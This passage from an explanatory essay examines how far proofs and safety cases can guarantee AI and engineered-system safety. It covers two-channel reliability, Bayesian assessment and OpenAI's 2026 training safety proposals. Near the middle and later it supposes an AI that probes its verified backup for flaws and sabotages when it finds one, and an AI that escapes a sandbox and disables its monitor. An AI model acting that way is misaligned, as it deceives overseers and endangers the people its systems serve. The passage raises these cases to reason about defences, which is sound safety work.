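| 1 in a trillion | 1% | Unknown | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.02% |

In the last row, a much weaker proof supports a stronger conclusion because the engineers have better evidence about the battery.

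These totals are for one year. If the heating rate never changes, the 1% doubt about it doesn't grow over ten years, but a battery that heats too fast could overheat in any of those years. With a 10% risk each year, it has a 65% chance of overheating within ten years, so the ten-year total is about 0.65%. Ten years without overheating would be evidence that the assumption was right and, by Bayes' rule, would lower the doubt from 1% to about 0.35%.

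When a proof has several assumptions, the doubts about them add up. If the engineers have 1% doubt about the heating rate, 0.5% about the thermometer and 0.5% about the cooler, the chance that at least one assumption is wrong is at most 2%, whether or not the errors are related. This is a serious problem for large systems. If a world model has a thousand assumptions, each with a doubt of 0.1%, the bound reaches 100% and is vacuous. The engineers also have to allow for assumptions nobody wrote down.

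### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

The inequality can be very pessimistic when a system has a second line of defence. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much credit to give a simple backup that may have no faults.

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its designers had to show only that it would fail on at most one in a thousand occasions when the reactor needed to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to claim that it has no design faults.

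If two systems each fail on one demand in a thousand, we shouldn't multiply those rates to conclude that both fail on one in a million. The same difficult demand may cause both to fail, just as one harmful action may get past two detectors.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore classify the simple channel as perfect or imperfect instead. It is perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. They assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The system then fails on a given demand only if the complex channel fails on it and the simple channel is imperfect.

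We can multiply the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand (*p*A) by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect (*p*B). Whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't depend on the demand, so knowing this doesn't help predict whether the complex channel will fail on a particular one. If *p*A is 0.1% and *p*B is 1%, the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

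This reasoning requires knowing *p*A and *p*B. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from our ignorance. The outcome of tossing a fair coin is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic and can be reduced by tossing it many times. The two channels are independent at the aleatory level, but an assessor's beliefs about them may not be. For example, if the complex channel fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so doubt the simple channel too.

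Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developers understood the requirements, in which case *p*A is 0.1% and *p*B is 1%. If they didn't, *p*A is 1% and *p*B is 50%. The averages are 0.19% and 5.9%, and multiplying them gives 0.011%. But averaging the products for the two cases gives 0.051%, more than four times as much.

To deal with this, Littlewood and Rushby collect every problem that could affect both channels into one probability, C. They assume that the system certainly fails if there is such a problem, which gives

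P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's averages for *p*A and *p*B when there is no shared problem. They suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for PA and one in 100 for PB. The total is then about two in 100,000.

C limits what better channels can achieve. If PA and PB were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. British assessors often reject any claim below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, however good the evidence looks. Littlewood and Rushby interpret these claim limits as an allowance for doubts that never fully go away.

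An incident in 2005 shows why such an allowance makes sense. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers still counted as healthy, even though its commands weren't reaching the pumps. The backup didn't help because it relied on the same mistaken idea of what counts as a healthy computer.

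Assessors can also avoid estimating C by stating how confident they are in each figure. If they are 95% confident that *p*A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that *p*B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. This rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", doesn't require the doubts to be independent, but here it leaves up to a 15% chance that the failure probability is higher.

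### What evidence supports perfection?

The best evidence that a channel is perfect is a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, and good reasons to think the specification captures every critical failure. Simplicity and a clean test record also help. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of PB between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* looks for further evidence in the operating records of earlier, similar systems. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

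A valid proof doesn't make a channel perfect, because the specification may be wrong. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instruments went blank. The aircraft had rolled at more than 40 degrees a second, a rate that a monitor was designed to treat as impossible. The monitor therefore registered a failed data connection and triggered a reset. It worked as specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented the problem.

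The battery's AI and its verified backup controller resemble another pairing of a complex channel with a possibly perfect one, but the probabilities can be multiplied only if the AI's failures are independent of whether the backup has a flaw. A capable AI might look for flaws in the backup, behave well if it finds none, and overheat the battery if it finds one. An operator who worries about this should disregard the AI's good record and treat *p*A as 100%. The bound is then C + PB, or about 1% in the example above, a thousand times higher than the product of 0.1% and 1%.

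### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors can use conservative Bayesian inference to turn a belief that a system is perfect into a probability that it will fail. They assume the worst about everything except the few beliefs they can defend.

Suppose a proof makes engineers 90% confident that the backup controller has no faults. They then call it 3,000 times in realistic conditions, and it works every time. If it does have faults, its failure probability could be anything. The worst case is a controller that fails about once in 2,900 calls, because one that failed much more often would probably have failed a test, and one that failed less often would be less dangerous.

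This worst-case controller has a 35% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so Bayes' rule lowers the 10% to 3.8%. The probability that the next call fails is therefore at most 3.8% divided by 2,900, or about one in 76,000. Someone who started by treating all failure probabilities as equally plausible would estimate that probability at about one in 3,000.

| Confidence before testing that there are no faults | Highest chance that the next call fails, after 3,000 passes |
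|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 76,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 810,000 |

These figures are usable, but they depend heavily on the first column, which is a judgement. The tests also provide little evidence that the controller is perfect. In the worst case, the remaining 10% probability is for faults so rare that 3,000 calls would almost never reveal them, so the engineers are still only about 90% confident of perfection after testing.

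### How a safety case combines the evidence

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power combine proofs, tests and expert opinion in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. They list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as experiments, expert opinion and data from operation. A safety case for the battery might look like this:

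| Claim | Support | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The controller calls the cooler early enough | Machine-checked proof | Whether 60 °C is the right limit |
| The battery heats by at most 2 °C a minute | Measurements of old batteries | Whether those batteries resemble this one |
| The cooler starts within a minute | 3,000 test calls | Whether the tests resemble an emergency |
| Nothing else can overheat the battery | Review by battery experts | Whether the experts have missed something |
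| The remaining risk is acceptable | Comparison with other grid equipment | How much risk the neighbours should bear |

The proof settles whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the other rows contain most of the doubt.

AI systems add more uncertain assumptions. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume a designed system with a fixed specification, whereas developers discover what a large model can do only after training it. A claim that a model can't do something dangerous may become false when someone finds a better prompt or trains the model further. Evaluators often have no correct answer to compare with, so they argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which may never have passed a formal assessment. A developer may also change a model without notifying the companies that build on it.

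A long safety case can also hide how little its readers understand. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn about hurried decisions and about AI-written documents, which can look coherent even if no person understands them. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise the case, and to list what they don't understand.

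Barrett and colleagues also want someone to check that each simplification is "true enough" for the decision. No battery's maximum heating rate is exactly 2 °C a minute in every condition, but that figure may be close enough for deciding when to turn on the cooler. The researchers tried their method on a fictional robotics company that uses an AI coding agent. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

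### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

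The technical safeguards cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For example, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, set thresholds that block further progress, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

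According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time.

Formal verification could support parts of such a case. The automatic pause must stop the run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit. This is easy to specify, and a verifier could prove it about the software that manages the run. It couldn't prove that an alert appears whenever a model misbehaves, because nobody has a specification of misbehaviour. That claim would depend on tests, and the decision to continue would depend on the managers' judgement. Giving each manager a veto helps if at least one is cautious, but they may all rely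 on the same flawed document.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Neither is a regulator, so outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's assessment of its own evidence.

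### One layer or a legal standard

A partial guarantee can be seen as one imperfect layer of protection among several. OpenAI takes this approach to safeguards in general. It concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and it now also monitors its frontier models in most settings.

The other layers lower *h* in the inequality. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assumptions behind a sandbox proof are wrong and an AI escapes. If a monitor stops nine out of ten escapes, the risk of an unstopped escape is 0.1%. But the monitor's success rate has to be measured for the situations where the proof has failed. If an AI that breaks out of the sandbox can also switch off the monitor, *h* is close to 100% and the second layer adds almost no protection.

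Regulators could instead make guarantees a condition for building or deploying powerful systems. Ammann has argued that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their systems meet the kind of safety standard applied to aircraft and nuclear plants. She also thinks proofs could help rivals cooperate, because each side can check a proof without trusting the other. This is an advantage over test results, which a developer can report selectively. However, the rivals still have to agree that the assumptions are true, and checking those may require access to each other's machines.

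OpenAI supports mandatory standards of some kind. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for national safety requirements based on what models can do. In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model, which developers currently measure rather than prove.

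If a regulator required developers to prove that the risk is below one in a million, a developer could comply by making stronger assumptions. For example, the proof is easier if it assumes that the battery heats by at most 1 °C a minute, but that assumption is more likely to be false than a weaker one. The rule should therefore limit *b* + *d*. However, the developer has an interest in understating *d*, and a proof checker can't correct that estimate. A claim limit like the British one would help by stopping developers from claiming implausibly small doubts.

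For now, the legal standard seems realistic only for proofs about components with short lists of testable assumptions, such as sandboxes, access controls and automatic shutdowns. A regulator could reasonably refuse to let a dangerous model run on software without such proofs. A proof about the behaviour of the whole AI system would depend on so many uncertain assumptions that it could be at most one part of the case for the system's safety.

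### The word "guarantee"

Participants in the debate over Ammann's reply to critics disagreed about whether "guarantee" is the right word. One of them, who works on these methods, argued that "Guaranteed Safe AI" is a misnomer if a guarantee is only one layer among several. Ammann doesn't claim that the approach solves every AI risk. She objects that critics present a false choice between complete certainty and estimates with no guarantee. A proven bound on a probability is a third option.

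Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every flaw. This is a good reason to demand proofs, but even if he is right, it shows only that a proof is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient. It doesn't justify calling every system that has a proof "guaranteed safe".

Ammann is right about the technical meaning, since mathematicians and engineers routinely use "guarantee" for conclusions that depend on stated conditions. But the name is misleading because it applies "guaranteed" to "safe", when the proof guarantees only that safety follows from the assumptions. Someone who hears that a battery is guaranteed not to overheat will not expect a 1% chance that it does. "Conditional guarantee" is more accurate. Engineers who quote the one-in-a-billion figure should quote the 1% in the same sentence.
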